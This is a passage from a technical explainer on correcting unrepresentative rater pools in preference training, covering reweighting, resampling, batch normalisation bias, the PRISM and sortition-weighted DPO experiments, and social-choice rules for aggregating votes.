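*Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares resampling with weighting. A group with population share $a$, pool share $f$ and gradient $g$ contributes $ag^2$ to the average squared gradient with resampling and $(a^2/f)g^2$ with weighting. If the town's two groups have equally large gradients, the total is 1.56 times as high with weighting. This ratio is the same design effect as before, and here it increases the noise in every training step.

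The noise also limits the learning rate. An and colleagues construct a loss with two low points, one for each group. The deeper one belongs to a group that makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample, so each example from that group has a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, drawing one of these examples moves the parameter by three times its distance from the deeper point, so it lands on the other side, twice as far away. After a few such draws, it ends up at the shallower point. The deeper point is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the group's weight, here 0.33. With resampling, the limit is 2. Smaller learning rates reduce this problem, but An and colleagues show that the weighted version can still spend more of its time at the shallower point.

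Resampling also did better than weighting in their experiments on real data. One task was to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, with about eight refusals for every acceptance. On a scale where 1 is perfect ranking, an unweighted network scored 0.928, a weighted one 0.931 and a resampled one 0.952. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because oversampling the rare class nearly doubles the dataset and all three networks trained for five epochs. In predicting house prices, resampling reduced the error by 23% and weighting by 10% to 13%.

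These results are consistent with Byrd and Lipton's. Resampling makes the steps steadier in a short training run, but if a network eventually fits every label, seeing some examples more often doesn't change the widest-margin boundary. Discarding examples does change it, because they no longer constrain the network. Discarding also wastes data. Balancing the town's pool by dropping 60 A raters would leave 40 people, compared with an effective sample size of 64 under weighting. In the model of Stromberg and colleagues, with an 80:20 split, $\delta=0.2$ and classes four standard deviations apart, the best weights give an error rate of 5.5% and discarding gives 9.1%.

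Copying B's comparisons four times is a non-random form of resampling. Each B label then appears four times per epoch, which makes it easier for the network to memorise. Random draws have a similar drawback. If the developer makes 100 draws with replacement from the town's 100 comparisons, on average each B comparison comes up 2.5 times and 53% of A's don't come up at all. If the developer draws again for every epoch, the missing comparisons can appear later.

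### Normalising weights within a batch

Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of comparisons at a time. If the developer weights the loss, each batch needs a denominator, and a natural choice is the sum of the weights in that batch:

$$\hat L_{\text{batch}}=\frac{\sum_{b}\omega_b\,\ell_b}{\sum_{b}\omega_b}$$

where $\ell_b$ is the loss on comparison $b$ and $\omega_b$ is its weight, $w_i/N_i$ as before. Sana and colleagues use this form to keep the training steps about as large as in unweighted DPO.

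The formula is the Hájek estimate applied to a batch, so it has the same bias. That bias was negligible over a pool of 100 raters. Here the sample is the batch, so the bias recurs at every step and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

In a batch of one, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so training is unweighted. In a batch of two from the town's pool, both comparisons come from A 64% of the time, one comes from each group 32% of the time, and both come from B 4% of the time. The weights only matter in the mixed batches, where B gets 80% of the total weight. B's average share of the gradient is therefore 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.04, or about 0.30, when it should be 0.50.

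The next table gives B's share for other batch sizes and the share for response 1 that the reward model would learn if every comparison used the same pair.

| Batch size | B's share of the expected gradient | Learned share for response 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 51% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 48% |
| 16 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 32 | 0.49 | 46% |
| Whole pool | 0.50 | 45% |

With batches of four, the reward model still scores the wrong response higher, even though every weight is correct. More uneven weights need larger batches. In the variant where each A rater labels 40 comparisons and each B rater labels 10, B's comparisons are scarcer and each has 16 times the weight of one of A's. With batches of 16, B's share is only 0.37, and the model again scores response 1 higher, at 51%.

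Sana and colleagues made 3,538 updates in two passes through 57,750 comparisons, or about 33 comparisons per update. They summed the weights across all devices before dividing, which matters because large models often leave room for only one or two comparisons per device. If 16 devices each held two of a batch's 32 comparisons and normalised them separately, B's share would fall back to 0.30. Sana and colleagues' weights vary more than the town's, so some bias probably remained even with the shared denominator.

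A developer can remove the bias by scaling the weights to average 1 over the whole dataset and then dividing by a constant, such as the batch size. The steps then vary in size, and gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the length of each step, would remove some of the weight from batches with many B raters. Alternatively, the developer can keep the denominator constant by giving every batch four A comparisons for each B comparison.

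Resampling avoids the denominator. Sana and colleagues note that their full loss is equivalent to choosing a rater with probability proportional to $w_i$ and then one of that rater's comparisons at random. A developer who builds batches this way and averages the losses without weights gets the correct expected gradient at any batch size.

### Settings and checks

For most preference datasets, the best default is to draw raters in proportion to their weights, with a new draw for each batch, and to train for only a few epochs. A developer who weights the loss instead should tune the learning rate with the weights in place, since a rate that works for unweighted training may be too high.

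The developer should choose when to stop training by measuring the loss on held-out raters, with all of a person's comparisons on the same side of the split. Using an unweighted loss would select the model that best suits the rater pool. Kimura and Hino describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies each held-out loss by its weight to give a nearly unbiased estimate of the loss in the target population. They also cite experiments in which such estimates were consistently too optimistic, so the developer shouldn't rely much on small differences between stopping points.

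If accuracy on the training comparisons approaches 100% for pairs with one rater each, the weights are losing their influence. Stopping training sooner or using a stronger L2 penalty will restore some of that influence, though Xu and colleagues caution that regularisation strong enough to do this may not improve predictions on new data.

A more direct test is to train the model three times: with no weights, with the intended weights and with much more extreme ones. If the three models' scores on new prompts differ no more than scores between random seeds do, the weights are having no detectable effect, however carefully the developer estimated them. For a stricter check, the developer can take prompts that many raters have judged, calculate the weighted share directly and compare it with the model's prediction. In the town, a model that predicts 52% where the weighted count is 45% has received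 only about half of the correction.

Results should also be broken down by group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a different scheme, which weights each combination of group and label to make the two unrelated. When a minority group had the higher rate of a medical condition, weighting raised the share of its cases that the models missed by 6 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed.

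## Experiments with reweighted rater pools

Most of the networks in the previous section classified images or bank customers, but two studies apply population weights to people's judgements of text. Eckman and colleagues simulated their annotators, so they knew what a representative group would have answered. Sana and colleagues trained language models on ratings from real people, so they had to find an outside standard to judge the models by.

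### Simulated annotators with a known answer

Eckman and colleagues, whose method of copying scarce annotations was described earlier, started with 3,000 English tweets. Fifteen people had labelled each tweet for both offensive language and hate speech. The researchers randomly kept 12 of the 15 and treated the share who said yes, $p_i$, as the truth about tweet $i$.

They then invented a population of annotators, half lenient and half strict. Lenient annotators call a tweet offensive with probability $p_i-b$ and strict ones with probability $p_i+b$, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The shift $b$ ran from 0.05 to 0.30, so the two types differed by up to 60 percentage points. They built four datasets for each value of $b$. The last column of the table follows from the formulas, for tweets where neither limit applies.

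| Dataset | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet | Error in the average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 | $-b/3$ |
| Skewed, full size | 9 | 3 | $-b/2$ |
| Reweighted | 6 | 3, each included twice | 0 |

The experiment includes the full-size skewed set because the other skewed set has only nine labels per tweet, and a model trained on it might do worse simply for lack of data.

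On each dataset the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is often used for classification. They used 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing, trained for five epochs, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Their main measure was calibration error, the average distance between the model's predicted probability $\hat p_i$ and the true share:

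$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat p_i-p_i\right|$$

They also reported F1, a score for yes-or-no verdicts that falls when a model misses offensive tweets or flags harmless ones.

For offensive language, the weights kept the calibration error close to that of the representative models at every value of $b$, and the error did not grow with $b$. Both skewed datasets gave larger errors, which rose as the two types of annotator differed more. F1 was similar for all four datasets and fell as $b$ increased.

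The improvement probably did not show up in F1 because F1 depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. At $b=0.30$, the smaller skewed dataset puts each tweet's share 10 points too low, which changes the classification only of tweets whose true share is between 50% and 60%. A reward model has to learn the share itself, so the calibration result is more relevant to preference training.

The hate speech results were less clear. Reweighting improved neither calibration nor F1, and for values of $b$ between 0.10 and 0.20, the representative models had the worst average calibration of the four. Eckman and colleagues attributed this to the rarity of hate speech (only 16.7% of the labels were positive) combined with the design of their simulation.

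The design alone could produce such a result. If none of the 12 original annotators called a tweet hateful and $b$ is 0.20, lenient annotators stay at 0%, because they can't go lower, while strict ones flag the tweet 20% of the time. The simulated population's share is therefore 10%, and a model that learns it perfectly will predict that. Models trained on the two skewed datasets learn to predict 6.7% and 5%. But the calibration formula compares every prediction with the original share of 0%, so the most skewed pool gets the best score.

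This problem disappears on difficult tweets, those with an original share between 40% and 60%, because the limits at 0 and 1 never apply to them. When Eckman and colleagues repeated the experiment on these tweets alone, the reweighted and representative models performed similarly on hate speech, and there were signs that both did better than the skewed models on calibration and F1. For offensive language, calibration again improved but F1 did not, even though F1 should have changed on these tweets. However, there were only 360 difficult tweets for hate speech and 267 for offensive language, so if the researchers split them as before, the test sets held only about 60 and 45 tweets.

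The simulation was nearly ideal for weighting. The strict annotators in the skewed pool were a random sample of all strict annotators, so the invariance and overlap conditions held by construction. Every tweet had at least nine labels, so the network could not fit every label on disputed tweets, which is why the weights still mattered after five epochs. Copying also reduced precision only slightly. With three labels counted twice, the reweighted set was as precise as eight equally weighted labels per tweet, compared with nine before copying. The experiment therefore confirms that the effect of correct weights can survive the training of a real network. *Graph-Preference Learning*'s results on simulated networks are evidence of the same kind, but neither study can show whether real raters meet the two conditions.

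### The raters in PRISM

Sana and colleagues used real raters from PRISM, a public dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid research. Participants answered a survey about themselves and then held up to six conversations with language models. They were asked to have two conversations on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country.

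Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn. An opening turn therefore yields up to six comparisons and a later turn only one, so many of the comparisons are between answers to the opening message.

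PRISM is much more varied than the early rater pools at OpenAI and Anthropic, with participants born in 75 countries, but it is still skewed. About 65% of participants were White, 59% had a degree, half were under 35 and only 7% were 65 or older. Just over half described themselves as non-religious. 26% lived in the United States and 23% in the United Kingdom.

Because participants chose what to talk about, weighting PRISM's raters also changes the subjects a model trains on. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones, and that women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Giving people over 65 more weight therefore also gives more weight to questions about elections. If the resulting model improves, the improvement could come from the new mix of subjects as well as the new mix of judgements.

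PRISM also contains a subset meant to represent the United States. Prolific supplied a sample that was supposed to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but it contained too many White and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues cut the 297 eligible participants to 230 to bring the mix closer to the census. White people remained overrepresented, and some groups still differed from their census shares by about seven percentage points. The matching did not account for education, income or politics.

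### Five models from the same ratings

Sana and colleagues started from Meta's open Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used the base versions, which predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions, so that earlier preference training would not affect the results. At each size, they compared the untuned model with four they trained using DPO. Each of the four received 3,538 updates of about 33 comparisons, regardless of the size of its dataset. The last column of the table follows from these figures.

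| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Single panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

The weights are each rater's chance of selection in the LEXIMIN lottery, and the single panel is one draw from that lottery.

The weighted and unweighted pools differ in two ways. According to the description of the training, the weighted pool applies demographic weights and, like the panel, divides each rater's loss by their number of comparisons, while the unweighted pool is ordinary DPO on all the pairs. A better result for the weighted pool could therefore come from the demographic weights or from the division by number of comparisons. The effect of the division is probably small, because PRISM asked everyone for the same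 number of conversations, but a run with the division and no demographic weights would have separated the two effects.

### A constitution as the standard

Nobody knows how a representative group of Americans would have rated the answers in PRISM, so Sana and colleagues scored their models against 75 principles that came from a different group of Americans. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had collected these principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* to train a model at Anthropic, using a written "constitution" to guide its behaviour.

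Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults and asked them to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions. An algorithm then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Each statement $s$ received a consensus score, the product over the groups $g$ of the share that agreed with it:

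$$\text{consensus}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree with } s\mid g)$$

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as instructions. To reach 0.723, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each.

This rule protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions on which weighting would matter most. In the town, 70% of group A and 20% of group B might support a principle that chatbots should offer grieving users secular comfort, for a score of 0.14. The opposite principle would have the support of 30% and 80%, for a score of 0.24. Both scores are far below 0.723, so the constitution would contain nothing about the issue that the reward model gets wrong. The principles that were included concern qualities such as friendliness, clarity and lack of bias, which few people oppose. PRISM's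 instructions, in contrast, encouraged people to talk about subjects on which they expected disagreement.

The people who contributed to the constitution and the people the weights aim to imitate also represent the United States differently. Huang and colleagues matched their sample on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which their survey company could not track. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Sana and colleagues set quotas on seven traits, but only two of these, age and gender, were among those Huang and colleagues matched.

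Following this constitution can even make a model's stated opinions less like the public's. Huang and colleagues trained one model on it and an otherwise identical model on the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude. On questions from American opinion surveys, the first model's answers were a worse match for those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. A high score for following the principles is therefore poor evidence that a model shares the public's preferences on disputed questions.

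To apply the constitution, Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 40 questions for each principle (3,000 in total). Each Llama model answered every question. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers, and repeated this five times per question with the answers in a new random order. The repeated rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.78. No humans judged the answers, so any biases specific to GPT-5.2 are part of the standard, and repeating the rankings would not reveal them.

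### Scores by model size

At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on the weighted pool beat the one trained on the unweighted pool in 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval: 50.6% to 53.4%). The single-panel model beat the unweighted pool's model in 61.8% of comparisons (60.2% to 63.4%) and the US subset's model in 57.6% (56.1% to 59.2%).

The next table gives the results for all three sizes. The score is the average number of rival answers, out of four, that GPT-5.2 ranked below the model's own, so a model that typically ranks in the middle scores 2.

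| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order is the same at every size and under six ways of combining the rankings. All six use the same 15,000 rankings of the same answers, so their agreement adds little evidence.

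A win rate of 52.0% means that in every 100 comparisons the weighted model won four more than it lost. The interval around that figure reflects only the choice of questions, not the randomness of training, since Sana and colleagues report one run for each dataset and size. If a new random seed typically moved the win rate by two points, 52.0% would be an unremarkable result. The weighted model also came out ahead at the other two sizes, but this adds only a little evidence, because it would win at all three sizes one time in eight even if the weights had no effect.

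The 3,000 questions also come from only 75 principles. Generalising to other principles requires allowing for clustering, because answers to questions about the same principle tend to be good or bad together. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of just 0.03 within each set of 40 questions would widen the interval enough to include 50%.

Length is a less likely explanation for the small gap. GPT-5.2 ranked the longer of two answers higher 53.7% of the time, a bigger effect than that of the weights. But length alone would produce the weighted model's 52.0% win rate only if that model gave the longer answer in about three quarters of comparisons.

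Sana and colleagues conclude that the benefit of representative data grows with model size, because the weighted pool's lead over the unweighted pool rose from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076 across the three model sizes. But preference training of any kind had a larger effect on the largest model, and the unweighted pool's lead over no training rose from 0.06 to 0.44. A model that learns more from its raters will also respond more to a change in who they are, so the trend may have little to do with representativeness. The largest model also comes from an older Llama release (3.1) than the other two (3.2), so size isn't the only difference between them.

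### Why the single panel scored highest

The panel's lead is larger than the weighted pool's, but this is weaker evidence for representative data than it appears. The weighted loss equals the panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could have drawn, so the two datasets are equally representative on average. The weighted pool also has ten times as many comparisons. If demographic balance produced the gains, the weighted pool should have done about as well as a typical panel, or better.

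Kirk and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a larger sample should have the advantage. They repeatedly drew between 10 and 100 people from PRISM's representative samples, let each group choose its favourite of the 21 models, and measured how much everyone in the sample liked the choice. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the whole sample liked less.

Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN covers rare combinations of traits better than the US subset does, and that it reduces the influence of individual raters' quirks by treating demographically identical people alike. Either could help explain the panel's lead over the US subset, but not its lead over the weighted pool, which takes its weights from the same lottery.

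Repetition could explain both. Since every model received the same number of updates, the panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times, the US subset's model about 12 times and the full pool's models twice. The untuned model was trained on none. The scores follow the same order at every size, although repetition cannot explain the difference between the weighted and unweighted pools. A base model still has to learn how to answer questions helpfully, and it may learn this faster from many passes over a few thousand comparisons than from two passes over many. GPT-5.2 would score more helpful answers higher under almost any of the 75 principles, whoever the raters were.

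Training on the two smaller datasets moved the 8-billion-parameter model's parameters further, by 0.28% of their overall size for the panel and 0.29% for the US subset, compared with about 0.24% for the full pool. To test whether this difference affected the ranking, Sana and colleagues also retrained the panel's model with 2,200 updates and the US subset's with 2,100, which brought all four distances close together. The ranking stayed the same. The panel's lead over the US subset fell from 0.341 to 0.315, and its lead over the weighted pool fell from 0.453 to 0.431.

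The rerun makes it unlikely that the panel won because its model had changed more. The original figures already counted against that idea, since the US subset's model changed the most and came second. But the rerun did not equalise repetition. The panel's model still saw each comparison about 12 times and the US subset's about 7 times, compared with twice for the full pool, so more repetition still went with higher scores. The rerun could not equalise both updates and passes, because one dataset was ten times the size of the other. Cutting the panel to two passes would have left it with about 350 updates, and it might then have lost for lack of training.

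The rerun also gives a rough idea of how much the scores depend on the rival answers and GPT-5.2's rankings, which were the only things that changed. The weighted pool's lead over the unweighted pool fell from 0.076 to 0.066, although the researchers had retrained neither model.

Representativeness could still explain the panel's lead if the weights had much less effect in training than their nominal values imply. Memorising labels and training in small batches can both weaken weights, while a panel avoids the problem by leaving raters out. But with only two passes and 33 comparisons per batch, neither should have cancelled most of the correction. The weighted pool gained 2.0 points over an even split, and the panel gained 11.8. If gains are roughly proportional to the correction a model receives, the weights would have had to lose about five sixths of their strength to explain the difference.

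The results may also be due to luck in the draw. Sana and colleagues drew one panel of 145 from the many that the lottery could have produced. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants gave noisy rankings of the 21 models, with collective preference spread fairly evenly over the top ten. Another panel could easily have trained a better or worse model. The intervals around the win rates treat this panel as fixed, and because there was only one draw, the results at three model sizes are little evidence of how other panels would have done.

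The panel's make-up also gives reason to doubt that it scored higher because it resembled the American public. Most of its members came from outside PRISM's US sample, yet it outscored a subset recruited entirely in the United States. The panel's quotas did cover traits that the US subset did not account for, such as religion and education, and these may matter more than where a rater lives. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these traits from that of the extra repetition.

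### A second dataset and a missing control

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a later version of the study for the machine learning conference ICML, adds a second preference dataset and concludes more cautiously in its abstract that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". On PRISM, the single panel still came first and the weighted pool still beat the unweighted one. The weighted pool was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data.

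Sampling theory predicts this, since a panel has the smaller effective sample size. The single panel's large lead on PRISM is the result that needs a special explanation, and the second dataset makes representativeness a less likely one.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* also tests several panel sizes, which could help separate the effect of repeating data from the effect of hearing from more people. If the number of updates stays fixed, a smaller panel means less data, repeated more often. Scores that improved as panels shrank would suggest that repetition matters more, and the reverse trend would suggest that hearing from more people does. The abstract doesn't report scores by panel size.

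The most useful control would be a model trained for the same 3,538 updates on data from 145 raters drawn at random from the pool, without quotas. This panel would match the original in size and repetition and differ only in composition. Neither the first version's experiments nor the second version's abstract includes such a control. If the model trained on the random panel also beat the one trained on the full pool about 62% of the time, the quotas would have contributed nothing to that result.

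A better experiment would draw ten panels with quotas and ten without, because a single random panel could differ by chance. It would train a model on each panel and check whether scores differ more between the two sets than within them. The 1-billion-parameter model would be adequate, as it ranked the datasets in the same order as the largest model. Ten runs each on the weighted and unweighted pools, with every rater's vote equalised in both, would show whether the two-point advantage holds across seeds.

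The test questions also need to change. If a random sample of the target population judged some disputed comparisons, like the one about the grieving user, researchers could measure each model's calibration error against real people, as Eckman and colleagues did against simulated ones.

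## What a representative average represents

If the weights are exact, invariance and overlap hold, and the network has fully minimised the weighted loss, the reward model reflects the target population's votes. It may still not reflect that population's interests or give each group its share of the replies.

### From vote share to model behaviour

For a single pair of responses, the fitted reward gap is the logit, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, of the share $s$ of the population that prefers response 1. The town's gap would be −0.20 whether the 45% who prefer the secular reply cared about getting it a lot or only a little.

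Nor does the share fix how often the finished model gives each reply. Training against this reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the reference model, as in RLHF or DPO, leads to

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In a neighbouring town that is 70% A and 30% B, with the same preferences within each group, 55% of residents prefer response 1. Exact weights give group B exactly 30% of the loss, but its favourite still gets the lower score on this prompt and on every other prompt where the groups divide in the same way. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, a penalty of strength 1 produces response 1 in 55% of cases. At a strength of 0.1, this rises to 88%, and at 0.01 group B's favourite almost never appears. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and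 NLHF* that without any penalty, the model always gives the response the majority prefers, however small that majority is.

### Many responses and the Borda count

With three or more responses, the vote shares may not fit any single set of scores, so the loss has to compromise. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare, and let $P(y\succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers $y$ to $z$. If the reward model can give each response any score, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

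$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its average vote share against a randomly drawn rival (a response drawn against itself counts as a tie). The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for RLHF on pooled preferences in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues extended it to DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

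Real networks only approximate this ranking, because the same parameters score every response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes a proof that a reward model restricted to a linear formula can rank response B above response A even when nobody prefers B to A.

The Borda score depends on $D$. Suppose the original town also considers a third reply, which offers only practical advice. The religious reply beats the secular one with 55% of the vote and the practical one with 60%, while the secular reply beats the practical one with 80%. If the developer draws all three equally often, the secular reply gets the highest reward, with a Borda score of 58% to the religious reply's 55%. If the practical reply makes up only 10% of draws, with the rest split evenly, the religious reply leads by 53% to 51%. The order changes when the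 practical reply passes 20% of draws, and adding raters would not prevent this.

It could pass 20% merely because the language model that writes the candidates keeps paraphrasing the same advice. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a remedy similar to weighting raters. The remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded regions of the response space and more to isolated ones. The developer must then decide how to measure similarity between responses.

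Shirali and colleagues checked how often the choice of pairs matters on 1,519 Pew survey questions, using rewards estimated from the answers. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. A developer who publishes rater weights should therefore also publish how the pairs were chosen.

### Averaging votes and averaging rewards

A developer might want the response with the highest average reward, which takes account of how strongly people feel. Votes can point the other way. Suppose 80% of people choose response 1 with probability 0.60, and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.11. If each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps are $\log(0.60/0.40)=0.41$ for the majority and $\log(0.11/0.89)=-2.09$ for the minority. The two averages are

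$$\text{vote share: } 0.8(0.60)+0.2(0.11)=0.502$$

$$\text{mean reward gap: } 0.8(0.41)+0.2(-2.09)=-0.09$$

Response 1 narrowly wins the vote, but response 2 has the higher average reward. The minority's strong dislike of response 1 counts for less in the vote than in the average because a rater's probability of choosing a response can't fall below zero, however large the reward gap.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but may prevent the others from affording college. Inclusion weights would help if the raters were richer than the target population, but not if most of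 the target population also did not need the grants.

When rewards are averaged, a decisive person with little at stake can outweigh a hesitant person with a lot at stake, because a Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently someone chooses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

You can't determine the average reward from pooled comparisons. If everyone chose response 1 with probability 0.502, the data would look exactly as in the example above, but the mean gap would be +0.01 instead of −0.09. Linking at least two comparisons to the same person helps, and Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much rewards vary between people and then approximately correct DPO.

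The average can be recovered exactly if every type of person labels every pair. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and everyone within a group has the same rewards. An A rater chooses response 1 with probability 0.7, and a B rater chooses it with probability 0.2. Both choose response 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and both choose response 2 with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Half of $\log(0.14/0.24)$ is −0.27, which is the average of the two groups' reward gaps. This method discards the 62% of pairs on which the two raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the language model directly and recovers the right answer must discard every disagreement.

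Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a developer could lose by relying on votes. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and let $\eta$ measure how reliably people choose what they like better. With one comparison per person, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility exceeds its own by a factor of at least about

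$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

Someone picks a perfect response over a worthless one 73% of the time at $\eta=1$, where the factor is 1.08, and 99% of the time at $\eta=5$, where it is 2.5. The factor grows as choices become more reliable because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. Nash learning from human feedback, whose target is a mix of responses that no other mix beats in a vote, achieves this factor. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when $\eta$ is large, and far worse when the model must stay near its reference model. These are worst cases, so the loss on a typical prompt may be small.

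### Ways to divide influence

The example of the neighbouring town shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining groups. The first two rows of the table assume that the model always gives the higher-scoring reply.

| Rule | Chance of response 1 | A residents given the reply they prefer | B residents | All residents | Needs group shares of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-share weights | 100% | 70% | 20% | 55% | Yes |
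| Equal weight per group | 0% | 30% | 80% | 45% | No |
| Priority to the worst-served group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | No |
| Replies in proportion to opinion | 55% | 52% | 47% | 50.5% | Yes |
| Each group's own favourite | 100% for A, 0% for B | 70% | 80% | 73% | No |

*Population-share weights* give each person equal influence, whatever group they belong to. On this prompt, no rule that ignores who is asking pleases more people. Shirali and colleagues argue that weighing people unequally requires strong justification. The main objection is that the same 30% can lose every time. When there are many responses, the Borda count also favours broadly acceptable compromises. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries come first despite having the lowest average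 reward, which some would call a fair compromise and others bland.

*Equal weight per group* makes sense when the groups are communities with equal standing, such as speakers of different languages whom a developer has promised to serve equally well. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the groups are divided. If the developer splits group A into graduates and non-graduates with identical preferences, group A gets two thirds of the weight, and the share for response 1 rises from 45% to 53%, which makes it the winner.

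Equal weights can also be more accurate, for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to imitate demographic groups and predict national survey results. Equal weights came slightly closer to the real answers than population-based weights, partly because the models made larger errors on the larger groups, which population-based weights count more. This is evidence about poor estimates for large groups and doesn't carry over to real raters.

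*Priority to the worst-served* addresses the persistent loser directly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $U_i$ measures how accurately the training labels capture person $i$'s preferences, $w_i$ is a fixed priority and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. At $\rho=1$ this is a weighted average, and lower values favour people with low $U_i$. At one of their settings ($\rho=-5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$), a small improvement counts about four times as much for someone at 0.6 as for someone at 0.9.

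Ding and colleagues use the formula to decide whose comparisons get human labels and whose get AI labels, but it could also guide how a loss is weighted. They prove that maximising the plain average can leave one group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's. They also prove that when $\rho$ is negative enough, the fixed priorities stop mattering and the result is whatever is best for the worst-served person. That person may belong to a group with very few raters, so a handful of noisy labels could decide the outcome for everyone.

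### Splitting the outputs

Proportional methods leave each person's vote alone and change what the model does with the result. Kim and colleagues want the chance of each response to be roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks a response first votes for it in every pair, so the share can't exceed the response's worst result, $u_i=\min_{y\ne y_i}P(y_i\succ y)$. The method then gives each response the probability

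$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With the three replies in the original town, the worst results are 45% for the secular reply, 55% for the religious one and 20% for the practical one. Dividing each by their sum, 120%, gives probabilities of 37.5%, 46% and 17%. Each reply's probability is guaranteed to be at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the share of residents who rank it first.

Proportionality reduces the number of votes a model wins. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both be proportional in this sense and always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote. In their test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time but gave some people's favourites no chance. The proportional method won 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its proportional share.

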